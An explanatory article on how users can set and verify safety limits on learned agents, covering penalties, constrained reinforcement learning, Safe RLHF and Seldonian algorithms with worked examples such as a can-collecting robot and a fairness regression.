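# What a user must know to constrain a learned agent safely

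## What does constraining a learned agent involve?

A learned agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions by a rule that a computer has derived from data. The mealtime dose calculator in an insulin pump can be such an agent, and so can the software that keeps a humanoid robot on its feet. Constraining the agent means setting a limit on some unwanted behaviour, such as dangerously low blood sugar or a collision with a person, and having good grounds, before anyone uses the agent, for expecting it to stay within that limit. The second part is the difficult one, because nobody wrote the rule by hand and often nobody can read it.

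Constraining a learned agent involves a designer, who creates the learning algorithm, and a user, who applies it to a problem and deploys the resulting agent. They can be the same person, but usually the designer has made a general tool and knows nothing about the particular patient or factory floor the user will apply it to.

### A robot that collects cans

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its actions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* introduces it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's battery is in one of two states, high or low. The agent can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to base and recharge. After each of these actions, the agent receives a number called the reward,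 which is one point per can and minus three if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

The result of an action is partly random. A search on a high battery may leave it high or drain it to low. A search on a low battery may leave it low or run it flat, and the rescuers then recharge it. The probabilities of these outcomes are called transition probabilities. The textbook gives them only as letters, so we will assume some figures. A search drains a high battery to low half the time and runs a low battery flat one time in ten. A search that doesn't run the battery flat brings in two cans on average, while waiting brings in one can and uses no charge.

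The transition probabilities and rewards together describe the environment. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and sensors.

A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. If the can robot always does the same thing in the same state, it has only six policies, from two choices on a high battery times three on a low one. A history is the record of one run, for example: high, search, two cans; low, search, flat battery, minus three; high again. With the figures above, searching in both states earns about 1.58 points per period over a long run and runs the battery flat roughly once in twelve periods. Searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one earns about 1.33 points per period and never runs it flat. An agent that maximises reward will therefore search in both states, because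 the reward from the extra cans exceeds the penalties for rescues.

In a real office, the user has data, typically histories produced by an earlier policy, rather than a table of transition probabilities. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) therefore treat a learning algorithm as a function *a* that takes a whole data set *D* and returns a policy, *a(D)*. Logs from another month would be a different *D* and might well produce a different policy.

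### Where a user can put a constraint

Almost all machine learning can be described as searching a set of allowed policies for the one that scores highest on an objective. The user's three main decisions are which policies to allow, what the objective should reward, and which search algorithm to use.

The can robot illustrates all three. A user who dislikes rescues could rule out every policy that searches on a low battery. The user could instead raise the penalty for a flat battery. With the figures above, any penalty over six points gives recharging the higher reward. Third, the user could choose an algorithm that compares all six policies exactly, so that it cannot stop early at a poor one.

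There is no obvious fourth place to put a constraint. The user does not write the policy, so a constraint has to work through something that goes into making it, and apart from the data, those three choices are all that goes in. A user can also add a safety filter, which blocks unsafe actions as the agent proposes them. But Thomas and colleagues point out that methods for keeping a system out of unsafe states amount to shrinking the set of allowed policies, and a filter is one of these methods.

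Each of these steps was easy because the figures were available. The six-point threshold follows from the transition probabilities, and different probabilities would give a different threshold. Even ruling out policies takes some care, because a policy's safety can depend on the robot's starting charge. A robot that waits when its battery is high and searches when it is low will never reach a low battery if it starts fully charged, but it may need rescuing on its first outing if it starts half empty.

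### What the user would have to know

Unlike the can robot, some robots are controlled by a neural network. The allowed policies for such a robot are all the networks of a certain shape, each with different weights that make the robot move differently. Thomas and colleagues imagine a user who wants this robot to obey Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human. The user cannot restrict the set to harmless networks, because the user does not know which ones are harmless. A penalty for harm does not guarantee safety either, because with finite data most reinforcement learning algorithms may return a policy that is worse than the best one, and such a policy may hurt somebody however large the penalty was.

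Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues conclude that, to make sure a robot will not harm a person, the user of an ordinary algorithm must have deep knowledge of the environment the robot will face, what each candidate network does, and how the learning algorithm works. The supplement to *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the version of their paper published in *Science* in 2019, repeats the passage almost unchanged.

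Taken strictly, the claim is slightly stronger than the argument for it. If a user could show that every network in the allowed set is harmless, they would not need to know how the algorithm chooses among them. Conversely, a user who understood the algorithm well enough to know that it never returns a certain sort of network would not need to study that sort. So the second and third demands can partly substitute for each other. Knowledge of the environment is harder to do without, because whether a network is harmful depends on where the robot will be and who will be near it.

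Ordinary users would lack this knowledge partly because of their backgrounds. Thomas and colleagues list a child with a LEGO robotics kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel, a scientist analysing data and a researcher building part of a self-driving car. Most such people know their own field well but have no training in machine learning or statistics.

Constraining a learned agent takes more than skill. The group's website, UMass' *AI Safety*, says it would be unreasonable to expect the user "(or anyone)" to know which weights in a large network would make a robot hurt someone. Users may also lack knowledge of the environment. In the site's diabetes example, a medical researcher may know exactly why low blood sugar is dangerous but not know the details of one patient's metabolism. Without those details, no one can tell which settings of the insulin calculator would cause low blood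 sugar. Of the three kinds of knowledge, only the third is one that a specialist, the designer, can be relied on to have.

Thomas and colleagues support this with an example far simpler than a robot, a straight line fitted to predict job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. In synthetic data with two equally large groups, the standard method overrated one group relative to the other by 0.67 on average, on a scale running roughly from −3 to 3. The gap came from the objective, because the line with the smallest squared error does not treat the two groups alike. A user might instead blame a difference in group size, biased records, too little data or the choice of a straight line, all of which the researchers had ruled out by the way they built the data. If a user can miss the cause in a problem with two adjustable numbers, they are unlikely to find it in a neural network.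 Although the argument rests on examples and the researchers did not survey actual users, the examples are hard to dismiss.

The starting point has not changed much since. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a real humanoid robot and a small drone. They still treat the transition probabilities as unknown, and still say that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a learned policy meets its safety constraints.

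Users can usually recognise bad behaviour, for instance by looking through logs of blood sugar and marking the days on which it fell too low. Thomas and colleagues build on that ability with their Seldonian algorithms, which take the user's definition of bad behaviour and do much of the analysis themselves.

### Four strengths of guarantee

"The robot will not harm anyone" can mean several things, and how much the user must know depends on the meaning. The table gives four versions, using the flat battery as the unwanted event.

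| Guarantee | Condition | For the can robot |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The event has probability zero at every step | The battery does not run flat |
| Bounded probability per run | Pr(the event occurs at any point in a run) ≤ a set limit | At most 1 working day in 100 includes a flat battery |
| On average | Expected total cost per run ≤ a budget | At most 0.5 rescues per day, averaged over many days |
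| Bounded probability of a bad policy | Pr(*g*(*a(D)*) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ | At most 5% of possible data sets lead the algorithm to a policy that breaks the user's limit |

In the last row, *g* is the user's chosen measure of unwanted behaviour, defined so that a value above zero means the policy breaks the limit. The symbol δ (delta) is the error probability the user accepts.

Most people think of a constraint as something the agent never violates, but Thomas and colleagues hold that machine learning cannot in general guarantee this. They say an algorithm that had to be certain of causing no harm could not act at all. Control engineers do prove such guarantees, but *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) stresses that safety guarantees come only from the assumptions built into the problem. A proof may hold, for example, only while the wind stays below the strength the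 engineer allowed for. Similarly, the can robot that recharges on a low battery never runs flat, provided that a search on a high battery cannot drain it completely and that the robot always makes it back to base. Weaker guarantees also depend on assumptions, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet some of the assumptions behind their proofs.

A safety requirement can set the probability that a whole run will be free of violations, without guaranteeing it. This is easy to confuse with a probability per step. One safety level that Brunke and colleagues define requires the constraint to hold with a set probability at each step. If that probability were 99.9% and the steps were independent, about 63% of 1,000-step runs would contain a violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the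 whole-run version a joint chance constraint and note that it is hard to solve directly, so most researchers approximate it or add assumptions.

Limiting the average cost is much easier, because a total cost has the same mathematical form as a total reward, and it is among the most popular choices. Users might not expect, however, that a policy can meet its budget on average while some runs far exceed it. *BCPPO* (2026) shows that a policy with zero cost in 95% of runs and a cost of *L* in the rest meets its budget whenever 0.05 × *L* is within it. With a budget of 25, the bad runs can each have a cost of 500. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of standard methods on navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode. Constrained policy optimization, a well-known method, had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, more than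 five times the budget.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe events per run also limits the chance that a run contains any, because that chance can never exceed the expected number. A user who holds the average to 0.01 events per run therefore also holds the share of bad runs to at most 1%. The limit on the average is stricter, however, and would rule out a policy whose rare bad runs each contain fifty events, even though that policy passes the per-run test.

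The first three guarantees describe a policy, which either meets them in its environment or does not, regardless of what anyone knows about it. The fourth describes the algorithm, and the chance in it comes from the data. Suppose the can robot's logs contain thirty searches on a low battery, each of which had a one-in-ten chance of running the battery flat. The algorithm rules out any action that has ever run the battery flat, then picks the highest-reward policy left. The chance that all thirty searches went well is 0.9 to the power 30, or about 4%, and in that case the algorithm does not rule out searching on a low battery and returns the policy that does it. Sixty logged searches would reduce the algorithm's chance of returning that policy to about 0.2%, but each low-battery search under the policy would still have a one-in-ten chance of running the battery flat.

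A full guarantee needs both figures because they measure different things. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, guarantees that the average cost stays within budget, with a stated probability over the randomness of learning. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels tumours as benign or malignant, where the user sets a limit of 0.1% on the probability of calling a malignant tumour benign. If δ is 5% and a thousand hospitals each train a classifier on their own data, at most about fifty can be expected to get one that breaks the limit, and no hospital can tell from the guarantee whether it is among them. The other 950 or so classifiers can still call a malignant tumour benign, but with a probability of 0.1% or less.

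The guarantee doesn't limit how bad the fifty can be. If they made the mistake every time, the overall probability of the mistake at a randomly chosen hospital would be about 5.1%, nearly all of it due to δ. Halving the 0.1% limit would barely lower that worst case, but cutting δ to 1% would lower it to about 1.1%.

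## Why is it not enough to forbid or penalise bad behaviour?

The can robot's user could easily prevent flat batteries by forbidding searches on a low battery or by setting the penalty for a rescue above six points. Both methods relied on knowing the transition probabilities. A user who doesn't know them can still try these methods, and several more elaborate ones, but each works only if somebody supplies a particular piece of knowledge. Thomas and colleagues' simple example of job applicants shows what that knowledge is.

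### Forbidding unfair predictions

The employer in the example fits a line that predicts aptitude from a résumé score for applicants from two equally large groups, A and B. In Thomas and colleagues' synthetic data, aptitude follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The résumé score is the applicant's aptitude plus random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The employer has data on 1,000 past applicants but doesn't know these distributions.

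The researchers measure unfairness with a discrimination statistic, *d*, which is the average prediction error (predicted minus actual aptitude) in group A minus the average error in group B. Predictions can be higher on average for one group and still give a *d* of zero, as long as that group's actual aptitude is higher on average by the same amount.

Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, minimises the mean squared error. With unlimited data, it predicts an aptitude of two thirds of the résumé score. The slope is below 1 because a high score is partly luck, so the best guess lies closer to the overall average of zero. Group A's average score is 1, so its average prediction is 0.67, a third of a point too low. Group B's average prediction is −0.67, a third of a point too high. The discrimination statistic, *d*, is group A's average error minus group B's, or −0.67, and more data cannot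 change it. Thomas and colleagues are slightly wrong to add that no curve would predict better than this line. The most accurate curve bends a little, but it would still leave *d* at about −0.65.

Suppose the employer will accept a gap of up to 0.1 in either direction. For a line with slope *s*, *d* is 2*s* − 2, so the acceptable slopes are between 0.95 and 1.05. An employer who knew this could forbid all other lines. But the first 2 in the formula is the difference between the groups' average résumé scores, and the second is the difference between their average aptitudes. If group A wrote more modest résumés and the difference in scores were only 1.5, the acceptable slopes would be between about 1.27 and 1.40, and every line in the old range would be unfair.

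The hard limit therefore requires two facts about the applicants that the employer can only estimate. Thomas and colleagues note that some earlier algorithms guarantee to stay within a safe set of policies, but assume the set is already known. Other researchers let users define the set through examples of good and bad behaviour, but offer no practical guarantee that the resulting set is right.

Fitting a separate line for each group could solve the problem only if the employer knew each new applicant's group, which a résumé usually doesn't state, and had enough data on both groups. In one case that Thomas and colleagues constructed, separate lines fitted to five people per group still gave an average discrimination statistic of 0.42.

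### How heavy should a penalty be?

Instead of forbidding lines, the employer can penalise them. The algorithm then minimises

mean squared error + λ × (size of *d*)

where the weight λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the employer would give up for a smaller gap. At zero, the result is ordinary least squares.

The right λ is hard to find, even for the researchers who designed the example. The text of Thomas and colleagues' 2017 preprint gives about 4.9 as the smallest weight that reduces the average gap to 0.1, but the caption of the accompanying graph gives 4.0. The published supplement gives 4.9 in both places. The researchers found the value by simulation, using 1,000 fresh training sets, which a real employer could not do. According to the preprint, half that weight leaves the average gap well above 0.1, and double the weight makes the predictions needlessly inaccurate.

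The printed formula gives neither value. With unlimited data, the best slope is 2/3 + λ/3 until it reaches 1, which makes the right weight 0.85. (A penalty on the square of *d* would need a weight of about 4.3, so the simulation may have used one.) The pattern is the same, though:

| Weight λ | Slope | Gap between groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.425 (half) | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
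| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.7 (double) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Choosing the penalty's weight, λ, also requires more knowledge than setting the hard limit. Suppose the noise in another company's résumé scores has twice the variance. The acceptable slopes are still 0.95 to 1.05, but the right weight is now 1.8, and an employer who copied the old 0.85 would get a gap of about 0.58. Thomas and colleagues explain the difficulty through units. A limit of 0.1 is in the same units as the predictions, so an employer can decide on it without analysing any data. λ sets how much the gap matters relative to the squared error, and the employer doesn't know how large the squared error will be.

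A very large λ doesn't solve this, because the algorithm can only remove the gap in the data it has. Even if λ is so large that the fitted line has no gap among 1,000 past applicants, roughly one training set in nine would still produce a line with a gap above 0.1 among future applicants. With 20 past applicants, about four in five would. Thomas and colleagues also found substantial discrimination in their experiments when data was scarce, despite heavy penalties. Their Seldonian algorithms explicitly allow for this sampling error.

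### More elaborate objectives

Multi-objective methods avoid fixing a weight in advance. They compute the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. For the applicants, the frontier consists of the lines with slopes from 0.67 to 1. Thomas and colleagues object that the user must still pick a point on the frontier, which amounts to picking λ. This seems a little harsh, since an employer could choose the line labelled "gap 0.1" without thinking about λ. However, the labelled gaps are estimated from the same data, with the same sampling error.

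Such methods suit trade-offs the user is willing to make. In diabetes treatment, the researchers would let an algorithm weigh good blood sugar control against the minor harms of long-term high insulin, but not trade either against dangerously low blood sugar.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome directly:

Pr(*g*(θ, *W*) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the policy, *W* stands for the conditions it meets, and *g* is above zero when the outcome is bad. Unlike in the Seldonian guarantee, the randomness comes from these conditions, and δ limits how often a given policy goes wrong. To check whether a policy qualifies, the user normally has to know the distribution of *W*. For the can robot, that includes the one-in-ten chance that a search runs a low battery flat. Some variants need only random samples or a set of distributions that includes the true one. But they tend to assume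 a convex problem, roughly one in which an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Thomas and colleagues knew of no variant that could handle even the applicants example.

Robust optimisation replaces the unknown distribution with a list of possible environments and picks the policy that does best in the worst of them. The choice of policy depends on how long the list is. If the can robot's user thinks a search on a low battery runs it flat at most 15% of the time, always searching earns at least 1.42 points per period, against 1.33 for recharging, so the robust choice is to search. If the user allows for 20%, the worst case for searching falls to 1.29 and the robust choice is to recharge. An unsure user can make the list longer, but a long enough list makes almost any useful action look too dangerous. Thomas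 and colleagues see a bigger problem, which is that if the user has put the unwanted behaviour into the objective as a penalty, robust optimisation still needs a weight, λ, for that penalty.

Risk-sensitive methods give extra weight to bad runs, for instance by maximising the average reward over the worst 5% of runs. They require little knowledge of the problem. But "bad" usually means low reward, which may not be what worries the user, and the standard methods offer no practical guarantee about the policy they return.

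### Can a formula supply the weight?

If users can't work out the weight, perhaps theory can. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty large enough to make the best policy as safe as possible whatever the task. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. The reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below what they call the Minmax penalty:

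min{*R*min, (*R*min − *R*max) × *D* / *C*}

*R*min and *R*max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. The diameter, *D*, is the greatest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability, *C*, measures how much the choice of policy matters for safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, over all starting states, in their chances of ending safely. *C* is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs. It is 1 if the agent's choices fully determine how a run ends and close to 0 if the ending is mostly luck.

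With rewards from −1 to 0 and a diameter of 10, the penalty is −10 if *C* is 1 and −100 if *C* is 0.1. The penalty must be this large because an unsafe shortcut can save the agent up to ten points. If the careful route lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.1, the penalty must be 100 points to offset that saving.

According to Nangue Tasse and colleagues' theorem, any reward below the threshold makes the optimal policy safe, and any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe. The second claim is false. In one counterexample, a safe goal and an unsafe state are each one step away, with original rewards of 0 and −1. *D* and *C* are both 1, so the threshold is −1. Raising the unsafe state's reward to −0.5 puts it above the threshold, but the optimal policy still goes to the goal.

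The first half is more useful and nearly right, but it holds only if the range of rewards includes zero. If every step earns exactly −1 point, *R*min equals *R*max and the threshold is −1, however long the safe route is. An agent can then end the run at once with −1.1 points, which is better than the −10 it would get by walking ten steps to safety. The printed definition of *C* also makes it zero whenever two policies are equally safe, and the formula then divides by zero. Comparing only policies that differ in safety would fix this.

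The revised version of *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) weakens the claim. It uses *D* and *C* only to bound the penalty, and reports that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it in reasonable time for all large problems.

Even a correct formula would not have helped an ordinary user much. To calculate *D* and *C*, the user would have to know how long every candidate policy takes in the environment and how often it ends badly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues accept that this is impractical and have the agent estimate a penalty as it learns. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, where a state's value is the total reward the agent expects from there on, and uses the difference as the penalty. In a simulated task with a robot among hazards, agents trained this way crashed far less often than those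 trained with standard constrained methods, though they earned less reward. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the work, centres on this rule. The user no longer has to choose a weight, but the agent receives the penalty only when it does something unsafe, so it must have accidents before it can learn to avoid them.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) (Garrett Thomas, not Philip) derive a threshold that needs less information. Their agent pays a penalty at every step for ever once it enters an unsafe state, and future rewards count for less by a factor γ (gamma) per step. They assume that once an accident has become unavoidable, it happens within *H* steps. For a car, *H* would be about the time it takes to brake to a halt. The penalty per step must then exceed

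(*r*max − *r*min) / γ^*H* − *r*max

where *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest rewards for a step. With rewards from −1 to 0, γ of 0.99 and *H* of 10, that is about 1.11 points per step, or 111 in total. The worst that can happen to a safe agent is to lose a point at every step for ever, which adds up to 100. The unsafe agent's penalty has to be a bit larger than that because it starts up to ten steps later. The total is much higher than the Minmax penalty of 10 mainly because the task never ends, so the safe agent has more to lose.

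An engineer is more likely to know a braking time than the diameter of an environment. Still, Thomas, Luo and Ma did not know *H* for their simulated robots, so they tried 5 and 10 and kept 10, which worked slightly better. Their result also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome. They sketch an extension to random outcomes, which needs further probabilities as inputs, but leave experiments to later work.

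Both formulas minimise the risk, however much reward is lost. A user who would accept an accident in 1% of runs cannot specify that limit in either formula.

### Letting the algorithm tune the weight

A constrained Markov decision process lets the user state such a limit. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the aim is to

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *b*

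The user chooses the limit *b* in units they understand, such as rescues per day. Lagrangian training, the classic method, turns this limit back into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight λ automatically. The algorithm repeatedly improves the policy on the score "reward − λ × (cost − *b*)", measures the policy's cost, then raises λ if the cost is over the limit and lowers λ if it is under.

Suppose the can robot's user allows one rescue per 24 periods. λ starts at zero and is added to the existing three-point penalty for a rescue. The robot learns to search all the time and runs flat once in 12 periods, so λ rises. When λ passes 3, the total penalty for a rescue exceeds six points, the robot switches to recharging, and λ begins to fall. λ ends up hovering around 3. The algorithm has found the right weight from experience, without being given the transition probabilities.

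The best policy within this limit chooses at random on a low battery, unlike the two the robot has been switching between. It searches five times out of seven and recharges otherwise, earning about 1.46 points per period. No fixed weight makes this policy score higher than all others, because at a λ of exactly 3 every mixture of searching and recharging has the same score. Users may also dislike random choices, for instance if two identical patients could get different doses. If the can robot's user insists on a policy that always does the same thing in the same state, the best one recharges every time the battery is low and earns 1.33 points per period. The best such policy is also harder to find in general. According to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial-Time* (2024), finding it is NP-hard for most popular kinds of constraint, while efficient methods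 exist for finding the best randomised policy under a limit on average cost.

Setting *b* instead of λ helps the user, and it moves much of the analysis into the algorithm. But the algorithm learns about the environment by trying out policies, including some that break the limit. The can robot has to run flat many times before λ settles. *Safe-support Q-learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) criticises most safe reinforcement learning methods, whether they use constraints or penalties, because the agent may still enter unsafe states during training. Training in a simulator avoids real accidents, but somebody has to know that the simulator is accurate, and a weight tuned on simulated patients may be wrong for new patients.

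*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes another option, which is to enforce a cost limit using only existing logs, with no new trials. Its proof assumes access to a routine that can find a nearly optimal policy from the logs for any reward it is given. That assumption is hard to meet if the logs contain few examples of some action.

Lagrangian training also has to converge, which isn't guaranteed. Convergence proofs commonly rely on Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to stay below the limit by some margin. The smaller the margin, the larger λ may have to become. A limit of zero accidents leaves no margin, since no policy can have fewer. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a limit of zero for the constrained methods in their comparison, so those methods' high crash rates may be partly due to a setting that such proofs don't cover. However, the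 researchers report that zero was the best limit they found.

In practice, some hand-tuning remains. To compare a Lagrangian method with their own, Thomas, Luo and Ma tried weight settings of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on four simulated robots. They chose 1,000 for two robots and 1 for the other two. An expert with a simulator can run such a search, but a patient with an insulin pump cannot. Even when training converges, the limit applies only to the average.

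### Limits on harmful answers

Developers now apply the same method to language models. They usually train a chatbot's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A single preference score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two often conflict. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) describes Safe RLHF, a method Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023 to separate them. Raters compare the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also label answers as harmful or harmless. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then train the chatbot to maximise reward while limiting cost. Both models are approximations and may be wrong about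 answers unlike those the raters saw.

Liu and colleagues do without the two models and consult raters throughout training. Their algorithms maximise helpfulness while keeping harmlessness at or above a level *b*, and they prove that training converges to the best policy. The proof assumes Slater's condition, and the algorithms cap λ at a value that depends on how far a policy can exceed *b*, so someone has to know that margin too. The proof also covers only policies that have a separate setting for every combination of situation and action, or are equally flexible, whereas a real language model shares its weights across all conversations.

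The limit also no longer has meaningful units. *b* is now a minimum for a discounted sum of harmlessness scores between 0 and 1, one for each step of a conversation, and few users could say whether it should be 60 or 90. Liu and colleagues have the raters judge whether each conversation is on the acceptable side of the limit, and the algorithm raises or lowers λ accordingly. To convert those votes into a distance from the limit, the algorithm needs a formula relating that distance to the share of raters who call a conversation harmless, which the researchers assume is known. If 70% of raters call a conversation harmless, it is 0.85 above the limit under the standard logistic formula but 0.52 above it under the standard normal one.

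## Can the user define bad behaviour and leave the analysis to the algorithm?

Finding the right penalty weight or the set of safe policies takes analysis that most users cannot do. Thomas and colleagues designed their Seldonian algorithms to do this analysis for the user. Users only have to say what they count as bad behaviour, how much of it they accept, and how often the algorithm may return a policy that exceeds that limit.

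### The designer's problem

An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the best policy. In the Seldonian framework, the designer searches for the best algorithm:

maximise *f*(*a*), subject to Pr(*gᵢ*(*a(D)*) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each constraint *i*

As before, *a(D)* is the policy that the algorithm returns. Each *gᵢ* measures one kind of unwanted behaviour and has its own error probability δᵢ. *f* measures how useful the algorithm is. If two constraints each have a 5% error probability, the chance that the policy breaks at least one can reach 10%, unless the user merges them into a single constraint.

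Thomas and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to require a fixed policy to be safe with 95% probability, because the policy either breaks the limit or doesn't. They also reject a rule that admits every policy the data support with 95% confidence, because it fails when there are many policies to choose from. Suppose an algorithm tests 100 policies, all of them unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one passes and the algorithm returns an unsafe policy. The Seldonian constraint excludes this algorithm because it applies to whichever policy the algorithm returns.

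Designers rarely find the best possible algorithm, and the framework doesn't require them to. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy the constraints, but it only has to try to do well on *f*.

### What the user specifies

The user only needs to know how to score data, not the value of *g* for any policy. For the job applicants, the employer can pair each applicant from group A with one from group B and subtract one prediction error from the other. These differences average to the discrimination statistic, and the algorithm can compute them for any line it considers. In a version for yes-or-no predictions, the user types a formula built from familiar quantities, such as the difference between the false positive rates for men and women.

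For reinforcement learning, the user scores histories. A day on which the unwanted event happened might get −1 and any other day 0. The constraint is then

*g*(new policy) = average score under the old policy − average score under the new policy ≤ 0

which means that the unwanted event must not become more common. A doctor can score days in this way without knowing which dose settings lead to the bad ones.

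The *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a free software library from Seldonian ML, lets users set constraints through a graphical interface, but they still need to do some programming to train a model.

### How the algorithm chooses and tests a policy

Most of the Seldonian algorithms that Thomas and colleagues built begin by splitting the data. Their regression algorithms use 20% of it to choose a candidate policy and the other 80% for a safety test. The test computes an upper bound that the candidate's true value of *g* exceeds with probability at most δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

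The split matters because a policy that looks safest on a data set has usually been lucky on it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Conformal Policy Control* about picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe, since this favours policies whose estimated risk is too low. The second part of the data played no role in choosing the candidate, so the candidate's luck does not carry over to it.

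A good candidate scores well on the main objective and will probably pass the test. The algorithm therefore uses the first part of the data to predict what bound the test will produce. One version doubles the predicted margin of error, because candidates that only just qualify on the first part would often fail on the second. A bad prediction makes the algorithm return No Solution Found more often but doesn't make an unsafe result more likely. The guarantee holds however the candidate is chosen, so the candidate can even be a neural network that nobody understands.

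Returning "No Solution Found" counts as safe, assuming the user will keep whatever they were using before. An algorithm that always returned this answer would satisfy every constraint, so the guarantee alone does not make an algorithm useful. A user who gets this answer can collect more data and try again, although each new run raises the overall chance of an error.

The user may also ask for something impossible. Suppose the employer wants both the average predictions and the average errors of the two groups to be within 0.1 of each other. For a line with slope *s*, the gap in average predictions is 2*s* and the gap in average errors is 2*s* − 2. These gaps always differ by 2, so no line can meet both limits, and the algorithm should nearly always return No Solution Found.

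Users can easily mistake the error probability δ, which limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, for a limit on the chance that a returned policy is bad. If every policy in the set is unsafe, a Seldonian algorithm with a δ of 5% returns No Solution Found for at least 95% of data sets, but any policy it does return is unsafe.

### A safety test in numbers

Suppose a user accepts a violation in at most 5% of runs and sets δ to 5%. The algorithm has 1,000 held-out runs of the candidate policy and scores each as 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if not. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the upper bound

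observed average + *b* × √(ln(1/δ) / 2*m*)

where *m* is the number of runs and *b* is the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores, here 1. With 1,000 runs the added margin is 3.9 percentage points. The candidate passes only if its observed violation rate is about 1.1% or less, which means at most 11 violations. With 100 runs the margin is 12.2 points, so the candidate fails even if it had no violations at all. It takes 600 runs without a violation to pass.

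Hoeffding's inequality is so cautious because it works for any scores within a known range. For events that either happen or don't, an exact test based on the binomial distribution is just as rigorous and much less demanding:

| Held-out runs | Highest observed rate that passes, Hoeffding | Highest observed rate that passes, exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.8% | 4.6% |

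A cautious test rejects many good policies. For example, a policy with a true violation rate of 2% is well within the limit, but it would fail the Hoeffding version of the test about 98% of the time if tested on 1,000 runs.

Both tests need far more data when the harm is rare. If the tumour classifier may miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours, a hospital would need about 3,000 held-out malignant tumours with none missed to pass the exact test, and about 1.5 million to pass the Hoeffding test.

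Because strict bounds can require impractical amounts of data, Thomas and colleagues also define quasi-Seldonian algorithms, which rely on assumptions that are reasonable but not quite true. They usually use Student's t-test, which replaces the range *b* with the spread observed in the data and assumes that the average of many scores follows a bell curve. They defend this by noting that medical researchers routinely use the same test. They concede that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm relies on, and ask designers to state them.

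The assumption works well for large samples of ordinary scores but badly for rare events. In the example with 1,000 runs, the t-test allows 39 violations, and a policy just over the 5% limit would pass about 6% of the time. With 100 runs it would pass about 12% of the time, more than twice the stated error probability. The problem is worse with only a handful of runs. If ten runs contain no violation, the observed spread is zero, so the margin is also zero and the candidate passes. A policy with a violation rate of 10%, twice the limit, gets through ten runs without a violation 35% of the time.

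### Job applicants and students

Thomas and colleagues tested both versions on their synthetic job applicants, with a limit of 0.1 on the discrimination statistic and a δ of 5%. In 200 trials at each data size, the strict algorithm never returned a line that exceeded the limit. It needed about 300,000 past applicants to return a line more than half the time, while the quasi-Seldonian version needed about 10,000 and kept its error rate below 5%. The employer with 1,000 past applicants would therefore usually get No Solution Found from either.

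Even the strict version requires one fact about the problem, the largest possible prediction error, because Hoeffding's inequality only works for values within a known range. The synthetic data come from bell curves, which have no largest value, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the researchers' own example unless someone cuts off the extremes.

With plenty of data, both algorithms tend to return lines whose discrimination is only slightly below the limit, since allowing more discrimination allows smaller errors. An employer who wants less discrimination than the limit allows can also add a penalty on discrimination to the objective. The weight λ then matters much less, because the safety test still applies if it is too low, and the employer only loses accuracy if it is too high.

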